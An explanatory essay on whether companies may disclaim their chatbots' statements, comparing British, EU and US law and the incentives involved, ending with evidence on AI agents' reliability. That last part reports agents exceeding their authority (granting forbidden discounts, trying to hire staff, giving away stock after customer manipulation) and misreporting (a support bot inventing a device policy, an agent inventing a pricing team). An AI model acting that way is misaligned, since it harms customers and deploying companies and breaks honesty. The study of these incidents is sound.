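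British consumers have more protection than property buyers had in the 1970s and 1980s. Schedule 2 to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a "grey list" of terms that may be unfair, including terms that limit a trader's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026), the regulator's guidance published on 22 July, applies this entry to terms stating that employees or agents have no authority to make binding statements. The CMA considers a term more likely to be unfair if it lets a company disown statements on which a consumer reasonably relied.

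The grey list only gives examples, and a term that lets a company disown its own messages is no fairer than one that lets it disown an agent's. A company would therefore have a poor argument if it claimed that the grey-list entry does not cover software because software is not an agent. The CMA is more tolerant of narrow statements, such as telling customers that staff are not authorized or qualified to do a particular kind of work, but it adds that the company may need to make sure its employees know not to do it. A company that publishes a similar notice about its chatbot should make sure the chatbot complies with it.

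### Entire-agreement clauses

An entire-agreement clause, often called an integration clause in the United States, states that the written contract contains everything the parties agreed to. A company could use one to argue that a chatbot's promise never became part of the contract. Air Canada may have had such a clause in mind when it referred to its tariff in Moffatt, but the tribunal never tested that defense. In the mailing-list discussion that Hedley started, the legal scholar Kelvin Low asked whether an entire-agreement clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

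These clauses protect companies from disputes about what somebody said in a shop or on the telephone. That justification is weaker for a chatbot's statements, because the company has a written record of them. The CMA gives "No verbal agreements will be honoured" as an example of an unfair term. It prefers a term in which the company accepts responsibility for commitments by its authorized agents and asks customers to get any changes in writing. A chat log arguably meets that request.

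Companies that sell services to British consumers face a more direct obstacle in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Section 50 can turn a statement about the service into a term of the contract, and section 57 prevents the company from excluding its liability for that term. Section 57 also rules out wording that would prevent the obligation from arising, which is what an entire-agreement clause is meant to do.

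However, section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* makes a statement subject to any qualification the trader gave the consumer "on the same occasion". A company could argue that a footer such as "AI can make mistakes" qualifies every answer above it. If a chatbot says that a gym membership includes the pool, a note that the pool closes in August clearly qualifies that statement. The footer does not change what the answer means, and if it counted as a qualification, any company could avoid section 50 with one permanent sentence. A court should therefore probably reject the argument, but the wording of the section does not settle the point.

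American courts are more willing to enforce these clauses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's promise or statement of fact about goods can create an express warranty, a binding assurance that the goods will match it. But Nowka (2015) finds that courts typically hold that a disclaimer or, especially, an integration clause defeats such a warranty. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a coat is waterproof, and she then accepts terms containing either clause, she may have trouble suing for breach of warranty based on the chatbot's statement.

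### Exclusions of liability

Under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a contract term that excludes or restricts liability for a false statement made before the contract has no effect unless it is reasonable, and the company relying on the term must prove that it is. Since 2015 the Consumer Rights Act has covered consumer contracts instead, but section 3 still applies to contracts with business customers.

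A company cannot avoid section 3 through careful drafting. Maitland Chambers' *First Tower Trustees Ltd v CDS (Superstores International) Ltd (2018)* describes a landlord that told a business tenant it knew of no environmental problems at a warehouse, although it knew about asbestos there. The lease contained a non-reliance clause, in which the tenant agreed that it had not relied on the landlord's statements. The landlord argued that this was not an exclusion clause. Estates Gazette reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that parties can agree to such a statement even if it is untrue, but held that a court must still ask whether the clause's effect is to exclude liability. The landlord could not rely on the clause because it was unreasonable. A term calling a chatbot's answers "suggestions" could face the same test if the company used it to escape liability for a false statement of fact.

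For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act asks whether a term or notice, contrary to good faith, causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The test covers notices outside the contract, so a company gains little by moving its disclaimer from the terms and conditions to the chat window. The CMA also criticizes several features that are common in chatbot terms:

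- Blanket exclusions are more likely to be unfair than ones limited to clearly defined circumstances.
- Adding "so far as the law permits" does not rescue an unfair term, because only a lawyer is likely to know what it means.
- Making consumers declare that they have read the terms is likely to be unfair, because most people do not read them thoroughly.
- A company must still take care when it gives advice free of charge alongside something it sells.

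Delta's terms state that its AI tools are free and include several phrases like "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Neither would do much to protect the airline if a British passenger relied on a wrong answer from one of the tools when buying a ticket. A company that uses an unfair term with British consumers may also be fined up to 10% of its global turnover or GBP 300,000, whichever is greater.

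A cap on liability is somewhat more likely to be enforceable than a complete exclusion. Under section 57, a company that supplies services may limit its liability for a binding statement, provided the consumer can still recover the price in an appropriate case. The cap must also pass the fairness test.

The British fairness rules derive from the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which has the same basic test. Its annex of terms that may be unfair also includes those that limit a company's obligation to respect its agents' commitments. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive covers only contract terms that the consumer did not individually negotiate, so a notice outside any contract may not be covered. The company could still break the separate rules against misleading commercial practices.

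The United States has no general equivalent of these fairness rules. According to McCoy's *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement* (2025), courts commonly enforce standard terms if the company gave reasonable notice of them and the consumer showed assent. The consumer's main defense is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce an extremely unfair term, usually because of both its content and how the company obtained agreement to it. McCoy thinks the available defenses are often hard to prove.

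A newer American Law Institute restatement has separate sections on deception and on a business's promises to consumers, according to the ALI Adviser's *Consumer Contracts*. LexBlog explains that the restatement treats deception as a general common-law defense to a contract term. Courts do not have to follow the restatement, and McCoy doubts that it will bring injured consumers meaningful relief.

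The Federal Trade Commission warned in its policy statement on deception that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. A company whose chatbot states a false refund period in a large chat window therefore cannot count on a disclaimer in a small footer to make the statement lawful, even if a court would enforce that disclaimer as a contract term.

### Business customers

Two businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree in advance which systems may commit them. Under the draft model terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, these are "eligible" automated systems. The parties can list particular systems in an annex, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. Each business then bears the legal effects of what its eligible system does, subject to whatever exception the parties choose for unexpected outcomes. The parties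 also agree not to challenge a contract merely because no human reviewed it.

Suppose a coffee wholesaler and a chain of cafés agree that only the wholesaler's ordering system is eligible. The wholesaler later lets its website chatbot negotiate as well, and the chatbot gives the chain 15% off. The draft offers three possible consequences:

- The contract does not cover the chatbot's actions, so the general law decides whether the discount is binding.
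- The wholesaler has broken the contract by using the chatbot.
- The wholesaler bears the legal effects of the discount, must compensate the chain for any resulting loss, and may lose the exception for unexpected outcomes.

The list therefore does not automatically protect the wholesaler. It is most likely to do so under the first consequence, because the chain agreed to a list that omitted the chatbot and would struggle to claim it believed the chatbot had authority. Under the third, the wholesaler is worse off than if it had listed the chatbot.

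This arrangement avoids problems that consumer disclaimers tend to have, because both sides have seen the terms before any system acts and the terms identify particular systems and purposes. It binds only the businesses that agreed to it. An online marketplace can include similar terms in its contract with each user to govern how users' systems deal with one another. An English court could still review some of these terms for reasonableness, but terms that apply equally to both sides should be easier to defend than the landlord's clause in First Tower.

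Some retailers now use attribution terms with consumers as well. TechSpot reports that on 22 March 2026 Target changed its terms to treat a purchase by a customer's authorized AI agent as a transaction "authorized by you". eMarketer's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* explains that the change concerns third-party shopping assistants. The new term makes customers responsible for their own AI agents, but does not disclaim what a chatbot says on Target's behalf.

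### A wrong refund deadline

Suppose a British hotel company's chatbot has a footer reading "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." On 20 May a customer asks about a room costing GBP 640, and the chatbot tells her she can cancel for a full refund until 14 June. The real deadline is 1 June. She books because of the later date and cancels on 10 June, but the hotel keeps her money.

The footer probably does not protect the hotel. She saw it in time, but it did not mention refund deadlines, and the chatbot gave her an exact and plausible date on the hotel's own website. Section 50 would probably make 14 June a term of her contract.

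A disclaimer saying "This assistant cannot change prices or policies" would not help the hotel either, because the chatbot appeared to be reporting the hotel's policy and she had no reason to think it was changing anything.

The disclaimer "Nothing said here forms part of your contract" would conflict with section 57 if it appeared in the hotel's terms. If it appeared beside the chat window, the hotel could argue that it was a qualification made on the same occasion, but a sentence that denies an answer all legal effect does not qualify it in any ordinary sense. The disclaimer would also have to pass the fairness test. "We are not liable for errors" would fail for similar reasons.

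An American hotel would have a better defense if she had clicked to accept terms containing an entire-agreement clause. A court might well enforce the clause against her contract claim, leaving her to argue that the chatbot's answer had misled her. Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?* describes a similar dispute, in which a customer says that Expedia's chatbot promised him a full refund on a USD 3,519 vacation if he canceled within 24 hours. He canceled and got half his money back.

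The British hotel would be much safer if the chatbot's answer had included "The deadline for your booking is the one shown on the payment page" and that page had displayed "Free cancellation until 1 June" beside the payment button. The customer would then have seen the correct date before paying and known that it applied. In Moffatt, a bare link to the correct policy did not show the customer the correct terms or make clear that they overrode the chatbot's answer. The hotel's wording would protect it mainly by correcting the mistake rather than by disclaiming responsibility for it.

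If she then asked about the two dates and the chatbot replied that it would extend her deadline to 14 June, the hotel could finally rely on its notice that the chatbot cannot change policies, and she would probably lose.

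## Should the law let companies disclaim what their chatbots say?

British law prevents companies from disclaiming much of what their chatbots tell consumers, while American courts often enforce disclaimers that a customer has agreed to. Legislators in either country could make disclaimers easier or harder to enforce. The hard case for them is a believable but wrong answer, such as an incorrect refund deadline. If the customer knows the answer is wrong, the law of mistake often protects the company already.

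### The case against disclaimers

Hinojosa starts from the company's control over its chatbot. The company decides whether to use one, sets its procedures and can monitor what it tells people. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, an economic analysis of human legal agents, Rasmusen (2004) explains why control should matter. He would generally place the loss from a mistaken contract on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. This is usually the principal, who selects, instructs and monitors the legal agent and can spread the cost of testing over many transactions. The argument about testing is even stronger for software. A shop can try 500 refund questions on its chatbot before launch and benefit in every later conversation, but a customer would have to run her own tests for a single purchase.

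Customers also have few ways to check an answer. Hinojosa points out that they cannot tell which is right if another page on the company's website contradicts the chatbot. Rasmusen describes a Pennsylvania case, *Rothman v. Fillette*, in which a lawyer settled his client's claim without permission, forged the client's signature and kept the USD 7,000. A lower court thought the other side should have taken precautions, such as comparing signatures or asking to contact the client, but the appeal court found these impractical. A chatbot's customer could telephone the company to confirm every answer, but a company that installed the chatbot to reduce calls would probably not want those calls.

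Customers can easily notice gross errors because they are present when the chatbot makes them. Rasmusen points out that outsiders would have no reason to be careful if mistakes never undid a contract, and that principals would have no reason to be careful if mistakes always did. If disclaimers were banned, customers would still have some reason to be careful, provided companies kept their defense against customers who knew of the error.

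Economists often argue that people can agree to a different rule if the law puts a loss in the wrong place, but Rasmusen thinks this fails when the unreliable agent also handles the negotiations. A customer who wants a more dependable answer cannot usefully bargain for it with the chatbot, and the website's standard terms are not negotiable.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with human staff. They argue that replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care, so the objective standard they propose for AI would bind the companies that use it. They add that a warning alone does not excuse careless design. That remark concerns people defamed by a language model, whom a warning to the model's users cannot protect, whereas a customer can at least read the warning. Equal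 treatment is also a limited argument against disclaimers, because a company that may publish a limit on its receptionist's authority could claim the right to do the same for its chatbot.

The last step in the argument is that disclaimers would reward companies for replacing staff with something worse. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, say that accepting faulty AI as an excuse would be a "massive handout" to companies. They ask why anyone would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and freed the employer from responsibility for mistakes. Their essay is mainly about the Munich ruling on Google's search summaries, but the argument applies at least as well to a returns desk, where the chatbot answers the same questions employees used to answer.

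Schneier and Sanders also object to letting a company choose which of its statements to honor. A disclaimer can give a shop that choice. If the chatbot quotes CAD 70 for a CAD 80 kettle, the shop can point to the disclaimer, but if the chatbot quotes CAD 90 and the customer pays, the shop may never look into the error. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and say they are comfortable with that.

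### The case for disclaimers

Other writers are much less comfortable with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), an essay by Dean Ball, argues that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits. Its examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers, social media and, above all, software. The pattern is suggestive but does not show that legal protection caused the innovation, since legislators may have protected technologies they already thought promising. The examples also concern liability for harm, and a company protected from that liability would still have to honor a price it had agreed with a customer. The Institute for Law & AI maintains that liability sometimes promotes innovation. It considers the case for liability strongest where the people harmed could not have made a contract with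 the company, which makes the case somewhat weaker for customers.

The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected strict liability partly out of concern for innovation, but it still required providers to take care and, according to CTILS, expected higher technical standards in fields such as health care and psychological counseling. Ayres and Balkin also favor a negligence rule for defamation, partly because such a rule should not deter useful innovation. Under either approach, a company that takes proper care can escape liability. A disclaimer would also protect a careless company, so concern for innovation is a better argument for making liability depend on fault than for allowing disclaimers.

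Cost is a more serious objection. A company that must pay for its chatbot's errors will try to recover the money through its prices. The Cato Institute compares this to selling every customer an insurance policy along with the product, whether or not the customer values it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, add that this insurance is expensive to run. In American product liability cases, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. They conclude that product liability often isn't worth its cost for widely sold products, where market pressure and regulation already encourage safety. They think one could apply the same method to services, though perhaps with different results. Their calculation deliberately leaves out fairness, which seems to matter most to Schneier and Sanders.

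Companies also have good reason to fear opportunists. On 17 March 2015, a technical error led American Airlines to sell business-class tickets from US cities to Beijing and Shanghai for USD 400 to 800 instead of the usual USD 4,500 to 5,000. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2015), customers made 1,194 reservations in five hours. The airline found social media posts that described the fares as a mistake and urged readers not to call the airline. It honored the 589 reservations customers had paid for but canceled the 605 they had placed on a free 24-hour hold. The department ruled that the airline should have kept the held fares available, and the airline agreed to offer those customers cheap tickets on the same routes.

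A chatbot usually makes a mistake in one conversation, so the mistake spreads more slowly than an error in a published fare. But people can share a method for getting a chatbot to make mistakes, as happened with the dealership in Watsonville. The law of mistake gives companies some protection, but they must show what each buyer knew or should have known, which is laborious with more than a thousand buyers. A disclaimer that worked against everyone would save companies that work and harm the buyers who honestly believed they had found a bargain.

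Another argument for disclaimers is that an honest warning gives customers useful information. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) makes this argument against a bill on chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals. Under the bill, a company could not escape liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine. The council calls this "strict liability for honest conduct". It wants a safe harbor for chatbots that identify themselves as AI, do not claim a license and refer users to a professional. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows the bill going to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, about when the legislature adjourned.

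The council's proposal makes more sense for medical advice than for customer service. A patient can take a chatbot's answer to a doctor, who may know better. Nobody outside a shop knows its refund rules better than the shop does, so a similar referral would have to send the customer to the shop's own staff.

Finally, adults may reasonably accept a less reliable chatbot in exchange for a lower price, just as some airline passengers accept less legroom for a lower fare. But passengers can judge legroom from a published measurement, while companies rarely say how often their chatbots are wrong. The argument is much stronger if the company publishes an error rate, charges less for using the chatbot and lets customers choose a more reliable channel.

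### Testing the claim about incentives

An invented example shows how a disclaimer affects a company's incentive to improve its chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains an error that costs the customer 400, in any currency, because she pays for travel she can't use. The expected loss is 400 ÷ 200, or 2.00 per conversation. A technical fix costing 0.40 per conversation would halve the number of errors, preventing 1.00 of that loss.

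| Cost per conversation | Company | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company liable, no fix | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Company liable, fix made | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Liability disclaimed, no fix | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Liability disclaimed, fix made | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The fix reduces the total cost by 0.60 under either rule. A liable company would make the fix because it receives all of that benefit. A company that has disclaimed liability would spend 0.40 and gain nothing directly. Over 100,000 conversations, it would save 40,000 by not making the fix, while its customers would lose 100,000 to errors it could have prevented.

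The incentive is even worse if the company keeps the money that the customer loses. A hotel that refuses a refund its chatbot promised gains from the error. If its disclaimer is effective, fixing the chatbot would cost the hotel 0.40 plus 1.00 in lost income.

The example assumes that every customer who loses money makes a claim. If only 30% did, the fix would save a liable company 0.30, less than the fix costs. The company would have a financial reason to make the fix only if at least 40% claimed. Many people do not pursue small losses, so unless regulators also acted, banning disclaimers would not give companies a financial reason to make every worthwhile fix.

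Legal costs could reverse the result. If every dollar of compensation required a dollar in legal expenses, liability would cost 0.40 for the fix, 1.00 in compensation and 1.00 in legal expenses. The total of 2.40 is more than the 2.00 that customers would lose under a disclaimer. Liability is the cheaper rule only if legal expenses are less than 0.60 for each 1.00 of compensation.

Chatbot disputes should usually meet that condition, because they are much simpler than product injury cases. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal fees came to about CAD 0.19 for each dollar of damages. That figure excludes the time both sides spent, but neither used a lawyer. Most companies could settle a similar complaint with a few emails.

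A company may also make the fix to protect its reputation. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of buyers punishing unsafe products, such as the painkiller Tylenol, whose market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. In the chatbot example, the fix costs 160 for every 400 conversations and prevents one error among them, so it pays for itself if each error would have cost the company more than 160 in future profit. An airline could easily lose that much when a regular business traveler switches to a competitor, but a souvenir shop would not, because most of its customers would not have returned anyway.

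Publicity can also work, as when BMW Toronto reinstated Quinn's offer after a broadcaster called. But Polinsky and Shavell concede that market pressure is weaker when losses are small, infrequent, concealed or difficult to trace to a product. Many chatbot errors fit that description. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the return period for her coat has ended, she may keep the coat and never learn of the mistake. Journalists are also likely to lose interest in such stories as they become common.

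Competition would solve the problem if customers knew enough. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a chainsaw guard that costs USD 25 and prevents USD 100 in accident losses. Buyers who understood this would pay for the guard, so manufacturers would fit it. Customers would likewise pay 0.40 to avoid a loss of 1.00, but they cannot see a chatbot's error rate.

A company could show that its chatbot is reliable by guaranteeing the chatbot's answers. This may happen with AI shopping assistants, because customers won't let an assistant spend their money unless they trust it. Schneier and Sanders ask why anyone would trust Visa's planned assistant if Visa would not take responsibility for an unwanted purchase. But people buying a coat are much less likely to compare shops by their chatbot guarantees.

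Even with a disclaimer, therefore, a large company with regular customers still has an incentive to improve its chatbot. A disclaimer is most likely to remove that incentive when errors are small or hidden, or when customers buy only once. Customers also have the most trouble protecting themselves in these cases.

### Positions in between

A legislature could take a middle course between banning all disclaimers and enforcing them all, such as making a chatbot's statements binding up to a cap. This would protect a small business from a rare but ruinous error and make its risk easier to insure. But a low cap might not give the company enough reason to fix its chatbot. With a cap of 100 in the invented example, the fix would save the company only 0.25 per conversation, so the company would not make it. Even if every customer claimed, the cap would have to exceed 160 to make the fix worthwhile.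 Rasmusen makes the general point that splitting a loss gives each side some reason to take care, but not enough. A cap linked to the price of the purchase would probably work better than a fixed sum, because a sum that covers most mistakes about coats would cover very few mistakes about cruises.

Alternatively, the law could bind the company unless a specific warning appears beside the promise. Suppose checking an answer with an employee takes time worth 3.00 to a customer. If the same warning appears in every conversation, she is right to ignore it, because her expected loss is only 2.00. But suppose all the errors occur in one tenth of conversations, and the company can identify that tenth and warns customers only there. One in 20 of those answers is wrong, so her expected loss is 20.00 and she has good reason to check. If everyone who saw the warning checked, and the employees' answers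 were correct, this would prevent all the errors at an average cost of 0.30 per conversation, which is better than the technical fix.

The calculation supports the argument that warnings are information, but only if the company uses them selectively. Companies would be tempted to attach a "specific" warning to every answer about money, so the law would have to give routine warnings no legal effect. A company that can recognize a question about a refund deadline can often also show the official deadline beside the answer, which is more helpful than a warning.

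Under a reliance-only rule, a company could withdraw a mistaken promise if it paid what the customer had lost by believing it. American airlines have operated under a rule of this kind. The US Department of Transportation's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares* explains that the department had generally made airlines honor mistaken fares once customers had paid, and had treated contract terms reserving a right to cancel such tickets as unfair and deceptive. From 8 May 2015, the department allowed airlines to cancel if they proved the mistake, refunded the ticket and paid any reasonable and verifiable expenses, such as a nonrefundable hotel room. The department described this policy as temporary, pending a final rule.

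This rule would stop opportunists from profiting from a chatbot's mistake, such as by flying to China in business class for USD 450. It would also have given Moffatt the same amount as the tribunal did, because the tribunal based its award on reliance. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2015) expected arguments over which expenses were reasonable, and warned that airlines would need protection against fraudulent hotel claims. Honest customers may also have losses that they can't document. Someone who booked a room because a chatbot said it was refundable has no receipt for the cheaper room she passed up. Reliance compensation therefore works best when a company withdraws a surprising offer within hours, and worst when a wrong statement of the company's own rules comes to light months later.

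The fourth possibility is to give companies a short period to correct errors. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 222-A* (2025) combines this with a ban on disclaimers. A company that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative could not disclaim liability for materially misleading information that causes a customer financial loss. But it would escape liability if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely" cured the harm within 30 days of receiving notice. The original version, included in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), covered only companies with more than twenty employees, while the amended bill covers companies of any size. The Senate's page lists the bill as still in an Assembly committee.

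The 30-day period answers the objection about legal costs well, because it gives a company a strong reason to settle a justified complaint before anyone sues. If such a rule had applied to Moffatt's claim, Air Canada could have ended the dispute within a month by paying the fare difference, instead of contesting it until 2024. The word "substantially" would cause some arguments, since a company might offer 80% of the loss and call the harm cured.

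A bigger weakness is that the company can wait for complaints. If only 30% of the affected customers in the example complained, the company could cure every complaint on time and still find it too expensive to fix the chatbot. The bill requires the company to correct "the information", but it is unclear whether that means telling one customer the right answer or repairing the chatbot. A better rule would make the company search its chat records after a justified complaint and compensate everyone who lost money on the same wrong answer.

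## How reliably do AI agents keep to the authority they are given?

How much a disclaimer harms customers depends on how often chatbots are wrong, and companies rarely publish their chatbots' error rates. The public evidence comes from incidents that customers reported, trials in which AI agents ran small shops, and tests in which software simulates the customer. An AI agent can exceed its authority in words, by stating a policy the company does not have, or in actions, by granting a discount its instructions forbid. It can also use the authority it does have poorly, which may cost the company just as much.

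### The one-device rule at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the company Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support why. A chatbot named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reports, but Anysphere had no such rule.

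The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, two forums popular with programmers. According to Fortune, the news spread quickly and people reported canceling their subscriptions. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that the company eventually clarified that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. Cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit.

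Unlike the chatbot in Moffatt, which offered more than Air Canada's policy allowed, Sam denied customers something they already had, so they had no promise to enforce. Anysphere still lost money because people believed the answer. A limit on refunds would not have prevented this, since Sam caused the loss just by sending an email.

The mistake came to light because it annoyed programmers who read the same forums and often work on more than one computer. Many other errors go unnoticed, so the incidents that reach the news are a skewed sample. In some of them, such as the one-dollar Tahoe and the 80% discount, customers also worked hard to produce the error. Nobody outside Anysphere knows how many questions Sam had answered correctly that week, so the incident shows that a support chatbot can invent a policy, but not how often that happens.

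### Project Vend

A trial can record an AI agent's routine behavior as well as its mistakes. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff, over the messaging service Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shop.

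Staff soon talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of USD 100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for USD 15.

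Most of this was bad judgment within Claudius's authority. Anthropic had given it control of prices, so a real shop in the same position would have had little chance of disowning the discounts. In one error more like Sam's, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, which in a real shop would have led to arguments about who had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports on running Claudius with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. However, it changed the models,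 tools and instructions over the same period, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, though the fall in discounts may be partly because staff had begun to tire of asking. But Seymour denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price each time. Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses.

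A few incidents in the second phase were clearer breaches of authority. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at USD 10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large January purchase of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters there got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

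### Discounts against instructions

Andon Labs ran similar machines at other technology companies, seven in all, with more than 500 users and six different models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists granting discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to" as a common mistake. This is more direct evidence about whether agents keep to their authority than anything in Project Vend's first phase, because the agents broke an explicit instruction. The report gives no figure for how often they did so.

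In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost USD 1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered USD 50 of store credit for USD 1, and one customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent offered him USD 1,000 of credit for his USD 1,000, but agreed to USD 50,000 after he told it to do the math correctly. It then let him pay the USD 1,000 out of the credit, leaving him with almost USD 49,000. When another customer asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent put the cost of the orders at about USD 493,000, against revenue of USD 40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. A real shop could probably have gotten out of these deals too, since the customers plainly knew something was wrong.

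A less dramatic incident is more worrying for companies. Someone from Andon Labs asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b who made sure that its prices were fair. The agent described a four-person pricing and finance team that reviewed every change, and gave their names when asked, but none of these people existed. Customers cannot rely on a chatbot's own claim to authority, but under *First Energy* and *Kelly v Fraser* they can sometimes rely on a report that someone else has approved a decision. A chatbot that invents approvals may therefore be more likely to bind its company than one that simply promises too much.

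False statements are also hard to count. Andon Labs monitors its agents with other AI models, but these receive only a short stretch of messages at a time and often cannot determine whether a claim is true. A monitor needs access to the real policy to detect an invented one.

The customers were also atypical. People at these companies tried to trick the agents several times a day at each location, which Andon Labs concedes may reduce realism somewhat. Ordinary shoppers are usually less inventive and mostly want a refund. The failure rate in an office full of AI researchers is therefore likely to be higher than in a normal shop, though a shop whose chatbot has become a target on social media may attract similar customers.

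### Later trials with real money

Newer agents seem harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that one editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper to make a request look officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. But the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which models have other reasons to refuse, so a forged letter asking for a 20% discount would have been a better test of whether Vendo kept to its authority.

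Vendo did worse at keeping track of orders. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. A shop's chatbot that relied on such records would tell customers their goods were on the way when the shop had not ordered them.

Agents running larger businesses have also lost track of information. Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm in April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the agent had spent more than USD 16,000 of its USD 21,000 budget and taken USD 5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, because the agent loses track of old orders when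 they drop out of that text. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, Andon Labs' store agent in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten a policy it had written itself. A limit on discounts can drop out of the text in the same way unless the deployer's software keeps putting it back. Chatbots that start afresh with each customer are less exposed to this than an agent that runs a shop for months.

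The two businesses' losses are little evidence of whether the agents obeyed instructions, because an agent can follow every instruction and still fail to attract customers. Luna's store had gone from USD 100,000 to USD 60,000 by September, with people still approving its decisions, but SFGate's reporter, whom Slashdot quotes, found no other customers there. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café was selling fewer than ten items or orders on most days in November, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

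Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that bargained on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an AI agent with USD 100 to spend. The agents posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over USD 4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents with so little human involvement.

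Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus got USD 2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid USD 2.45 less when buying. The median price was USD 12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for USD 65 when Opus was the seller and USD 38 when Haiku was. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

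Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. A shop that lets its chatbot negotiate should therefore expect little from telling it to be tough. If customers use stronger models than the shop does, the shop may lose a little on every sale without anyone breaking a rule, and each sale would bind it.

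### Testing an agent against a written policy

Unlike these trials, a family of tests called τ-bench (tau-bench) compares an agent's conduct with a fixed list of right answers. The AI agent receives the written policy of an invented airline or online shop and tools for looking up and changing records. A second language model plays a customer with a particular request, and a program scores the result after their conversation ends.

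Suppose the policy allows refunds on a cheap fare only within 24 hours of booking. A simulated passenger who booked three days ago asks for a refund and keeps insisting. The agent should look up the booking, refuse the refund and leave the record unchanged. If it issues the refund, it fails the task, even if it handled the conversation politely.

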